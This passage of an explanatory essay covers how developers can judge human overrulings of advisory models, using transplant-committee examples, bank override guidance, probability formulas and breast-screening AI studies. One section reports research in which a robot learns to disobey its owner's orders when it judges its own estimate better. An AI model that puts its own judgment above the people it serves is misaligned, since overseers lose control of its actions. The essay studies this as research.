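| Agreement with the model | 78% | 89% |
| Committee's wrong decisions | 100 | 125 |
| Wrong decisions among agreed cases | 15 | 82.5 |

The 500 unexamined cases produce no overrulings, so all 110 come from the examined half. In the unexamined half, the committee has the model's 15% error rate and gets 75 cases wrong instead of 50. The committee and the model agree in all 75. In the examined half, both are wrong in another 7.5 cases on average.

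The model's accuracy is still 85%, and the committee's has fallen from 90% to 87.5%. But agreement has risen by 11 percentage points, so a manager who tracks it may conclude that the model has improved. The committee also has fewer overrulings to learn from, and the cases where it agrees with the model contain more than five times as many mistakes as before.

### Keeping some judgments independent

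The committee can judge cases before it sees the model's advice, judge some cases without it, or re-review cases in which it agreed with the model. These remedies catch different problems and have different drawbacks.

Judging first gives developers an unaided judgment in every case. If it takes one minute per case, each member spends 200 minutes a year on 200 cases. The invented committee probably has time for that, but for British cancer teams, which have two to three minutes per case, it would lengthen the discussion by a third to a half. Members who know that advice is coming may also give their first judgment little thought. Others may defend their first judgment to avoid looking inconsistent, even when the advice is good.

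Withholding the advice in a random share of cases removes the temptation to wait for it. The model still makes a prediction, but the committee doesn't see it. Staff have to choose the cases at random, because if they withheld advice only in easy ones, agreement would be high for that reason alone. Even then, the committee's judgments aren't perfectly independent, since members who have used the model for years may have come to judge cases as it does.

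If the committee withholds advice in a tenth of cases, it has 100 such cases after five years. In the example, the committee and the model agree on about 78% of them, compared with 89% of the cases where members saw the advice and adopted half of it unexamined. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the committee would probably detect the 11-point gap. After one year there are only 20 cases and the margin is about 18 points, too wide to be useful. Withholding advice in a fifth of cases would narrow the five-year margin to about 6 points.

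Withholding good advice can add mistakes or prevent them, depending on how the committee uses the advice. Without it, the committee makes about 10 mistakes in 100 cases. If members could always tell which side was right in a disagreement, they would make only 1.5 with the advice, so withholding it would add up to 8.5 mistakes. If they adopt half the advice unexamined, they make 12.5 mistakes, and withholding it prevents 2.5.

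The cases without advice also give developers a cleaner set on which to test the model. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who similarly recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. Clauser worries that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update changes its performance.

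In the example, the committee and the model independently reach the same wrong answer in 15 cases. Having the committee judge first or withholding the model's advice doesn't reveal these cases. Later outcomes won't reveal them either, since the standard in the example is the committee's considered judgment. The only way to find them is to re-review cases where the committee and the model agreed.

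A random sample of 100 of the 780 agreed cases contains about two of the 15 mistakes. If a new panel is no more accurate than the committee, at 90%, it will probably find both but also object to about ten correct decisions. A panel with the whole file and half an hour per case might reach 99%, which would cut the false alarms to about one but take 50 hours of meetings. The review is more useful when the committee defers to the model, because a sample of that size then contains about nine mistakes.

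The reviewers shouldn't know what the model recommended or how the committee voted. Mixing in some overruled cases would help hide both, and it would avoid the one-sided second look that Coiera criticized in the Bengaluru study. The panel also needs some members from outside the committee, since people with the same blind spots will approve the same mistakes.

### What pooled reasons reveal

Several overrulings with the same explanation can expose a fault, even though any one of them may be a matter of taste. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, staff who dismissed a computer alert could type a reason. These comments were kept for audits, and nobody routinely acted on them. Then a student researcher happened to notice that staff sounded frustrated in some of them.

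Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) followed this up in *Cranky comments*. Of the 282 rules that had triggered alerts, 120 had received at least ten comments. The researchers read a sample of 4,868 comments and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rules' logic. They found 62 rules were broken, meaning that each had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. Another 13 didn't account for an important fact in the chart.

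One rule recommended beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed that drug under a different class. One user wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Another rule warned of low or missing potassium results whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Correcting this error cut the rule's alerts from 977 a week to 474.

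Irritation in the comments was a better sign of a broken rule than the frequency of comments. When the researchers ranked the 120 rules by how often the comments contained irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. When they ranked the rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so that a random choice would have found. The comments averaged 25 characters, so the hospital decided that staff could read them all every day.

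These alerts followed fixed rules, so the researchers could check them against their stated logic. An advisory model that weighs children against waiting time can't be checked that way, and an angry comment about it may express a difference in values. The comments are still worth reading, especially when a committee overrules the model only 44 times a year. If nine comments mention that a parent is raising children alone, the developers know which fact to consider adding.

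*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes daily reviews of such comments in Boston and Nashville. One comment, that a patient had "already received beta blocker", revealed that another alert also overlooked carvedilol. Adding the drug to that alert's list cut the number of alerts by 97%.

The researchers also sorted a random sample of 200 pieces of feedback. In 19%, staff reported that the alert had fired inappropriately. Another 12% involved facts the software couldn't read, such as a doctor's spoken approval, and 22% gave a clinical exception or another reason for the override. The same comment box therefore collected model errors, missing facts and legitimate exceptions, and someone had to open the patient's chart to tell them apart.

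Reason fields can also be left blank or filled with useless entries. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers millions of overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which explains almost nothing. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were meaningless characters such as "Gjgfh". In Boston and Nashville, the review teams tried to reply to users who left feedback through a separate link, which may encourage more useful comments.

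### The rules for banks in 2026

US bank supervisors have withdrawn their specific advice on analyzing overrides. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, also rescinded the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

The new guidance doesn't mention overrides. It recommends user feedback and comparisons with real outcomes, but only in general terms. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI. In November 2026, the OCC published a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework includes a section on human-in-the-loop controls (OCC, 2026), but it is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for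 banks (Newsroom America, 2026).

The withdrawn documents still offer useful practical advice. In 1997, the OCC told banks to track overrides by reason and by how the loans later performed, and to calculate separate rates for overridden approvals and overridden rejections. Suppose an admissions model recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the board rejects 30 of them and admits 35 of the other 700. The overall overruling rate is 6.5%, but the board rejects 10% of the applicants the model recommends and admits 5% of those it doesn't. Some banks left borderline scores out of their override analysis, which the OCC considered inappropriate.

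Between the two documents, supervisors changed their assumptions about whether the model or its users were at fault. In 1997, the OCC treated excessive overrides as a misuse of the model and wanted banks to phase out any that they could not show to be effective. The 2011 guidance, in the text published by the FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer, treats overrides as a sign that the model has limitations. According to the guidance, the model often needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently improve results.

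The 2011 guidance also warns that people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and that a close match with another model or data source can be falsely reassuring. Both documents required banks to check how their overrides turned out.

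## Estimating who was probably wrong

Without waiting for an outcome, developers can estimate the chance that the committee was right to overrule the model. They need to know how often the model is right when it is as confident as it was in this case, and how often the committee is right.

### A formula for a single overruling

Suppose a case has two options. Call the probability that the model's recommendation is right p, and the probability that the committee's decision is right h. When the committee overrules the model, one of them is right and the other is wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that the committee is right and the model wrong is (1 − p)h, and the probability of the reverse is p(1 − h). The committee's share of the total is therefore:

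Chance that the committee was right = (1 − p)h / [(1 − p)h + p(1 − h)]

The invented committee is right in 90% of cases, so h = 0.90.

| p | Only the committee is right | Only the model is right | Chance that the committee was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.060 | 86% |
| 0.85 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 50% |
| 0.97 | 0.027 | 0.097 | 22% |

The row for 0.85 reproduces the 135 correct overrulings out of 220. An overruling is equally likely to be right or wrong when the model and the committee are equally reliable, and is more likely to be the committee's mistake when the model is more reliable.

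An overruling is therefore weaker evidence that the model was wrong as the model improves. If developers raise the model's accuracy from 85% to 95% and the committee's stays at 90%, overrulings over five years fall from 220 to 140, and the committee is right in only 45 of them, or 32%. The committee still catches nine in ten of the model's errors, but the model makes fewer of them. Developers who kept siding with the committee out of habit would now be wrong in about two-thirds of overrulings.

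An average can hide large differences between cases. Suppose p is 0.73 in half the cases and 0.97 in the other half, which still averages 0.85. The committee again overrules the model 220 times, but it is right in 77% of the 158 overrulings in the less confident half and 22% of the 62 in the more confident half.

Developers also have to use the right probability. A model that predicts votes gives the probability that the committee will accept its recommendation. With h at 0.90, the committee accepts 90% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones, so:

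Probability of acceptance = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

In the kidney case, the model gave patient A 81%. If that is the probability that A is the right choice, there is a 68% chance that the committee was right to overrule the model. If it is the probability of acceptance, p is about 0.89 and the chance that the committee was right falls to 53%.

With three or more options, both sides can be wrong, and a single figure for the committee's accuracy is too crude. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) instead use a table of how often a person gives each answer when each option is correct. They multiply the model's probability for each option by how often the person gives their chosen answer when that option is correct, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In one example, a person labels a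 picture of a bear as a dog. The calibrated model gives "bear" a probability of 0.78, and combining this with the person's answer lowers it to 0.74. Across a set of distorted photographs, people were wrong about 10% of the time and the model 11%, but the combination was wrong 6.6% of the time.

Such a table is useful even with two options. Suppose an admissions board accepts 95% of the applicants it should accept but rejects only 80% of those it should reject. At p = 0.85, the board has a 74% chance of being right when it rejects an applicant the model recommended, and a 46% chance when it admits one the model advised against.

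### Errors in common

A model can share the committee's mistakes because it learned from the committee's decisions or works from the same file. Shared mistakes don't lead to overrulings, so in the overrulings that remain, the side that makes fewer mistakes overall is more likely to be right. The next table shows the chance that the committee was right to overrule, with its accuracy held at 90%.

| Errors that both sides make | Model right in 85% of cases | Model right in 95% of cases |
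|---|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 61% | 32% |
| Half of the more accurate side's errors | 67% | 25% |
| All of the more accurate side's errors | 100% | 0% |

Developers can estimate how many errors the model and committee share if they know how accurate each is. In 1,000 cases, the 85% model makes 150 errors and the committee makes 100. If they shared no errors, there would be 250 overrulings, and each shared error reduces that total by two. If there are only 150 overrulings, they share 50 errors. Developers should count disagreements between the model and the committee's private judgments, since deference to the model also reduces overrulings. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* similarly estimates the correlation between human and machine judgments from data.

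*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an extreme case in which the model extracts everything the file can reveal about the right answer and the committee has only the file. The committee's decision then adds no information, so its chance of being right when it overrules the model is 1 − p. At p = 0.95 this is 5%, but the formula gives 32% because it counts the same evidence twice.

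The invented committee is more accurate than the 85% model, so it must either have facts that aren't in the file or read something in the file better than the model does. Nobody who has only the file can beat a model that uses all the information in it. Once the model is more accurate than the committee, developers can no longer be sure that the committee has either advantage.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the effect on the same kind of distorted photographs, using 28,997 labels from 145 people. They raised or lowered a model's confidence without changing its answers, then combined each version with the human labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. In another experiment, the model saw images of skin lesions, while a simulated person had only the patient's age, the patient's sex and the lesion's location. There, the best-calibrated version did give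 the best combined predictions. So the formula is most reliable when the committee and the model work from different facts.

### The broken leg

Sometimes the committee has a fact that settles the case. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, retold in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a statistical model predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that this person has just broken a leg can safely ignore the prediction, however accurate the model usually is.

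Suppose the model is 97% confident that patient A should get the transplant, but A told a nurse this morning that they no longer want one. The formula puts the chance that the committee was right to choose patient B at 22%, although the committee was almost certainly right. The formula describes all overrulings at that level of confidence, and most of them involve no such fact.

The committee's reasons can help separate correct overrulings from mistaken ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 97% are right. The 30 errors all come from facts outside the file, and the committee knows all of those facts. If it correctly overrules those 30 and mistakenly overrules another 97, it is right in 24% of its overrulings. If it cites a specific outside fact in 35 overrulings, including all 30 correct ones, it is right in 86% of those 35 and in none of the other 92. Nalisnick and colleagues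 show that a rule that has only the file generally can't identify these cases as well as one that also has the missing facts.

Facts the model lacks seem to matter a lot in some jobs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomized trial at Georgia State University, which estimated that about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. That estimate doesn't show how often the advisers were right. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), also about college advising, notes that even people with extra information often misjudge when to override an algorithm. In the forecasting experiments that *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews, people used extra numerical data poorly but handled rumors and advice better.

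Dawes once tested the broken-leg argument on Oregon's admissions committee (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*). He had devised a rule that screened out applicants with low grades and test scores, and told his colleagues they would see only those who passed. He then secretly included any failed applicant who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For each of them, some applicant above the cutoff had a comparable strength. A fact the rule leaves out should therefore change a decision only if it distinguishes the options, as a broken leg does.

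Doctors have sometimes done better than models by using extra facts. In one study, an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues point out that the examination may have revealed something the score didn't include. If so, the doctor would be right to overrule the score, but this wouldn't show that people combine facts better than formulas do. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in hospital better than doctors' judgments did.

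A committee can be worth listening to even if it is less accurate than the model. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the useful question is often whether human judgment can improve the best available algorithm, regardless of which is more accurate on average.

### Split votes and difficult cases

The committee's 90% accuracy is an average over close and unanimous votes. Suppose each of its seven members is right 72% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right in about 90% of cases, but its reliability depends heavily on the margin.

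| Vote | Majority is right | Chance that it was right to overrule at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 72% | 31% |
| 5–2 | 94% | 75% |
| 7–0 | over 99% | 99% |

Real committee members are not independent. If six of them always follow a seventh who is right 90% of the time, every vote is unanimous, and the committee's chance of being right at p = 0.85 is still 61%. This is why private judgments are more informative than final votes. In the kidney case, the members privately favored patient B by 4 to 3 and then voted for B by 5 to 2. With p at 0.89, the committee's chance of being right is 25% based on the private split and 68% based on the final vote, so the developers' choice of which vote to count determines whether they side with the model or the committee.

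Accuracy also varies with the type of case. Suppose the committee is right in 70% of the cases that depend on waiting time, which make up a fifth of the total, and in 95% of the rest. Its average is still 90%, but at p = 0.85 the chance that it is right when it overrules the model is 29% in the waiting-time cases and 77% in the others.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose trusting experts on the types of case where they are consistent. They studied workers at a child abuse hotline, who decide which reports need investigation. Only one worker judges each report, so the researchers couldn't compare judgments directly. They fitted a model to the workers' past decisions and looked for cases in which its predictions were confident and depended on the decisions of many workers. They then trained a second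 model on the workers' decisions in those cases and on what later happened in the rest.

Consistency can also come from a shared mistake or bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't rule this out. A committee that always undervalues waiting time would look reliable by this standard.

### How many reviews it takes

To replace the assumed 90% with a measurement, developers can send overrulings to a blind review panel. If the panel finds that the committee was right in a share s of n overrulings, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

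Margin = 1.96 × √[s(1 − s) / n]

With s at 61%, a year's 44 overrulings give a margin of about 14 percentage points, and five years' 220 give about 6. Developers can then run the formula backwards to find the committee's overall accuracy:

h / (1 − h) = [s / (1 − s)] × [p / (1 − p)]

With p at 85%, one year of reviews puts h between 83% and 95%, so the developers don't yet know whether the committee is more accurate than the model. Five years of reviews narrow the range to 87–92%.

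These figures depend on p and on errors being independent. Reviewing a random sample of all cases measures h without either assumption, and 44 such cases give a margin of about 9 points. Estimates for separate types of case take much longer. If a year's overrulings fall evenly into four types, each type has only 11 and a margin of about 29 points.

The panel makes mistakes too. If it is right 90% of the time and the committee was right in 80% of its overrulings, the panel will judge the committee right in about 74% of them. More reviews won't correct this underestimate, or any errors that the panel and the committee both tend to make.

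### When the model is overconfident

The biggest danger is a wrong value of p. Suppose the model gives a p of 0.99 for a type of case in which it is right only 70% of the time. With h at 0.90, the formula puts the chance that the committee was right to overrule at 8%, when the true chance is 79%.

In 1,000 such cases, the model makes 300 errors. The committee corrects 270 of them and wrongly overrules 70 good recommendations, for 340 overrulings in all. Developers who trust the 0.99 will estimate that about 28 of these overrulings were correct, when 270 were. They will dismiss nearly all the corrections in the cases where the model most needs them.

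Kerrigan and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. They varied a model's confidence without changing its answers, then combined those answers with human labels. As the model became overconfident, the combined error rate approached the model's, because the human labels could no longer change the result. They note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. In their experiments, ten cases with known answers were enough to improve calibration noticeably. But their correction applies the same rule to every case, so it may not fix a model that is overconfident only about one group, such as single parents.

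The number of overrulings can signal a problem before anyone knows who was right. If the 0.99 were accurate, the committee would overrule about 11% of these recommendations, but it overrules 34%. In 20 cases, that means about seven overrulings instead of two. Seven or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the 0.99 were accurate. Either side could be at fault, since a committee that was right in only 66% of these cases would also overrule 34% of them. This warning sign can't be relied on if the committee defers to the model.

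If developers are certain that p is 0.99, no number of overrulings will change their estimate, so they can protect themselves from a wrong estimate by allowing for some doubt. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the 0.99 is accurate and a 10% chance that the model is right in only 70% of these cases. After one overruling, the chance that the model is right in only 70% of cases rises from 10% to 26%. The chance that the committee was right is 27%, compared with 8% if the developers had been certain of the 0.99. Further overrulings of the same type raise both the 26% and the 27%.

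### Learning from fallible instructions

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that must learn what its owner wants. The robot has to infer from the owner's orders how much weight the owner gives each feature of an action. The owner sometimes gives bad orders, but very bad ones less often than slightly bad ones. After each order, the robot can obey or take the action that looks best given its estimate of the weights.

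If the robot has an accurate model of the owner, acting on its best estimate is on average at least as good as always obeying, and better unless the owner never makes a mistake. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the good orders. When the owner made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn but eventually had a larger advantage over blind obedience. By the same logic, developers lose some of this advantage if they treat every overruling as a model error.

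A wrong model of the owner can reverse this result, but misjudging how error-prone the owner is does little harm, at least if the robot uses the weights that make the observed orders most likely. That misjudgment scales all the weights equally, so the same action still comes out best. The formula for overrulings is more sensitive. If h is 0.80 instead of 0.90, the committee's chance of being right at p = 0.85 falls from 61% to 41%.

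Missing features do more damage than irrelevant ones. If the owner cares about something the robot has no record of, the robot obeys less often than it should and can do worse than if it always obeyed. Irrelevant features make it obey more often than it otherwise would, but it still does better than if it always obeyed. This is a reason to tell a transplant model whether a parent is raising children alone, even if the developers aren't sure it matters. With only 44 overrulings a year, however, they can't reliably estimate the weights of many extra facts.

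Milli and colleagues also devised a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the action that was ordered. They nearly always should, so if they often don't, the robot is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check made the robot do better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

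Developers can look for overrulings that no weighting of the model's facts would explain. Suppose patient A has waited longer, stands to gain more years and has more children, but the committee chooses patient B. If each of those facts can only count in a patient's favor, no set of weights on them explains the choice. One such overruling may be a slip, but several suggest that the model lacks a fact, even if it was confident.

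### Whether the disputed case is itself evidence

Philosophers also debate what people should believe when someone they consider an equally good judge disagrees with them. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that they should give both opinions equal weight. Suppose two friends watch a horse race and disagree about whether Horse A or Horse B won. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right, the disagreement would be evidence that the first friend is the better judge. After many such races, that friend would be almost certain of this without ever having checked a result, which Elga considers absurd. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the bootstrapping that Goldberg tested.

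Developers can make this mistake with an overconfident model. If they accept its 0.99 without checking it, they can explain 340 overrulings in 1,000 cases only by lowering their estimate of the committee's accuracy from 90% to 66%. The formula then gives a 2% chance, down from 8%, that the committee was right when it overruled the model.

Disagreements alone can't show who is more reliable. In the invented example, the committee is right 90% of the time and the model 85%, and the committee overrules the model 220 times in five years. If their accuracies were swapped, the committee would still overrule the model 220 times.

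On Elga's view, a person's confidence after a disagreement should equal the chance of being right that they would have given themselves before thinking about the issue, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances can include how tired or confident each side was and how absurd each found the other's answer. If two friends calculate each person's share of a modest dinner bill and get $28 and $280, the one who got $28 can reasonably be confident, because an answer that seems absurd is usually wrong. The formula for overrulings follows the same principle if developers estimate p and h from other cases. They can lower h because the committee took four minutes or left a report unopened, but not just because it disagreed with the model.

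Elga's critics think this ignores the evidence about the issue itself. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that if two people have the same evidence, which of them is more reasonable typically depends on whose conclusion it supports. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), he holds that people should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that they disagree. *More hope for conciliationism* reports that views like Elga's have drawn mostly negative attention since the early debate.

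Kelly's objection is persuasive in the kidney case. If the unread page shows that patient B's immune system will probably reject the organ, that matters more than the committee's track record. But the model's confidence can't substitute for that page, because the formula already includes that confidence as p. Someone has to read the file and judge the case afresh. If that reader is independent, developers can then count the disputed case as evidence about who is reliable. Whether every disagreement justifies this effort is a separate question.

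## Checking overrulings against later outcomes

For some decisions, developers can wait to find out whether the model or the committee was right. Breast screening provides the clearest evidence, because panels of radiologists often overrule AI programs, and a cancer that a panel dismisses is usually diagnosed within a few years.

### How follow-up exposes a mistake

Many screening programs use double reading, in which two readers examine every mammogram. If the readers disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a panel decides. British centers call this arbitration, and some also use it when both readers want a recall. A cancer that the panel dismisses may cause symptoms before the next appointment, which makes it an interval cancer, or a reader may find it at the next screening, three years later in Britain.

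In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers and followed the women's records for 39 months. The human arm used the recall decisions that two readers had originally made. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with a Google program's. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each center's usual rules. They looked at the images before they saw anyone's opinion. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes around the areas that the program had marked as suspicious, but no scores. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

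The table shows specificity and sensitivity (the share of cancers that led to a recall) before and after arbitration. Before arbitration, a case counts as a recall if either reader wanted one.

| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| 352 cancers found at the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
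| 136 interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| 235 cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

The 100% is true by definition, since the original readers found those cancers by recalling the women. Overall sensitivity looks low because the total also includes cancers found up to three years later.

In the AI arm, arbitration raised specificity by 8.6 percentage points among 44,879 women without cancer, so the panels removed about 3,900 false alarms. It lowered sensitivity by 16.2 points among 723 women with cancer, so the panels also dismissed about 117 cancers that had been flagged. These counts are calculated from the percentages, and some of the recalls came from the human reader rather than the program. The same calculation for the human arm gives about 2,300 false alarms removed and 56 cancers dismissed.

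Before arbitration, the AI arm caught about 70 more cancers than the human arm. The panels' decisions eliminated nearly all of that gain, leaving a difference of about nine cancers, which could easily be due to chance.

The panels still had good reason to distrust the program. Warren and colleagues counted 3,124 cases in which the program recalled a woman without cancer, and the panels overruled 2,307 of them. The panels also overruled its recall of 93 women who did have cancer, so by that count they were right in 96% of 2,400 overrulings. But the program's flag was informative even after a panel rejected it. Of those 2,400 women, 80 (3.3%) had an interval cancer or a cancer at the next screening, compared with 0.8% of all the women in the study.

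### Right for the wrong reason

Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases, the program had marked the wrong place. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the program had found one but missed another.

In the 36 cases, the panel may have correctly seen nothing wrong in the marked area and missed a cancer elsewhere. The program's recommendation to recall the woman was correct, but it had marked the wrong area. The invented committee's table would count such a case as "only the model", although neither the panel nor the program had found the cancer. Developers who credit the program with all 93 cancers would reward it for marking healthy tissue. To avoid that, they need a record of the area the program marked as well as its recommendation.

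Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found the same problem when they tested the program alone on mammograms from 115,973 women. It flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, but it marked the cancer itself in only 58.1% of those. Some of the other flags were probably correct only by chance, since the program also flagged 5.7% of women without cancer.

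Other programs also mark the wrong place. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The program in the study gave an intermediate or elevated risk score to 10 mammograms that radiologists had cleared before a cancer diagnosis, but it marked the cancer in only three of them.

A later cancer also doesn't always mean that the panel overlooked something. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew the diagnoses reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They classified 19 cases as truly negative and 8 as clear misses, and found fainter signs in the rest. The AI program had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A panel that dismisses a mammogram with no visible cancer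 has judged the image correctly, even if the woman becomes ill a year later.

The London panels may have rejected correct marks for two reasons. The program often marked too much, with an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes in the 93 cancer cases where the panels overruled it, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. The panels could also see earlier mammograms, which the program does not use. About three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is less suspicious, so comparing images helps a panel dismiss false alarms, but it may also lead the panel to dismiss a slow-growing cancer.

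### Colleagues' flags and the program's flags

In the London study, each panel saw one human opinion and one from the program. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial allows a direct comparison between flags from radiologists and flags from an AI program. Two radiologists and the program read mammograms from nearly 55,000 women. At least one of the three flagged roughly 5,500 of the women, and a consensus discussion then decided which of those to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results that Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in 2025. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

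| Flagged by | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one colleague as a woman flagged by only the program. Among the women they recalled, however, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged by only the program. They also recalled more women flagged by two radiologists than women flagged by one radiologist and the program, although cancer was ten times as common among those recalled in the second group.

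The 22% figure covers only the flags that the panel accepted, so it is weak evidence that the panel should have accepted more. A panel that recalls only 46 of 1,000 flagged women presumably chooses the most suspicious, and the next 100 might include ten more cancers or none. Dembrower and colleagues also point out that the recall rate might be low because the program flags signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, rather than because the panel mistrusts it. They planned to check the dismissed flags for interval cancers once enough time had passed, but no such analysis seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

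Some experimental evidence suggests that the source of an opinion matters. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were told in half of their cases whether the first opinion came from a person or a program. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors in those cases, compared with 13.6% in the others. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the program had correctly marked, so their extra suspicion of it also led to mistakes.

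*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which recorded disagreements in both directions during ordinary screening. Radiologists at 12 sites could choose to use an AI viewer, and at least one reader used it for 260,739 women. Readers using the viewer began by reading each mammogram without help. If they saw nothing suspicious but the program rated the images highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to reconsider. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156.

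The program also tagged some mammograms as clearly normal. Readers sent 8,032 of these to a consensus discussion anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Not all of these referrals were deliberate overrulings, because often only one of the two readers used the viewer that showed the tag. Still, about one in five accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 400 discussions of mammograms tagged normal.

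*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a project in Aberdeen that covered 10,889 women. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI program's results. If they did not recall a woman whom the program had flagged, other readers reviewed the case with the program's marks. The 1,345 reviews led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. In four of those 11 cases, routine arbitration had already ended in a decision not to recall the woman.

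The reviewers upheld the original decision in 1,290 cases and gave their reasons. In 54% of these cases, the images had not notably changed since the last mammogram. In another 30%, the marked area had harmless features, and in 7% it was a calcified blood vessel. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 decisions were wrong, because the three-year follow-up isn't available.

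### What became of dismissed suspicions

Apart from the London study, the best long-term evidence on dismissed flags comes from Norway and concerns human readers only. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analyzed records of 487,118 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram there, and if either finds anything suspicious, it goes to a consensus discussion. These discussions dismissed 30,242 mammograms. Within two years, 117 of the women had an interval cancer, and radiologists found cancer in another 277 at the next screening. Together, these cancers followed about 1.3% of the dismissals.

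After adjusting for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening, Martiniussen and colleagues found that dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screening, compared with women whom both readers had cleared. But women whom the radiologists recalled, and whose further tests found no cancer, also had higher odds, at 1.8 and 1.7 times respectively. A suspicious mammogram therefore seems to indicate some extra risk even when there is no cancer to find at the time. The panels probably missed some cancers, but fewer than we would infer from the 2.4 and 2.8 alone.

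A randomized trial can compare whole workflows without judging individual dismissals. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). A hospital can use such a result to decide whether to adopt a program, but developers can't use it to tell which overrulings to learn from.

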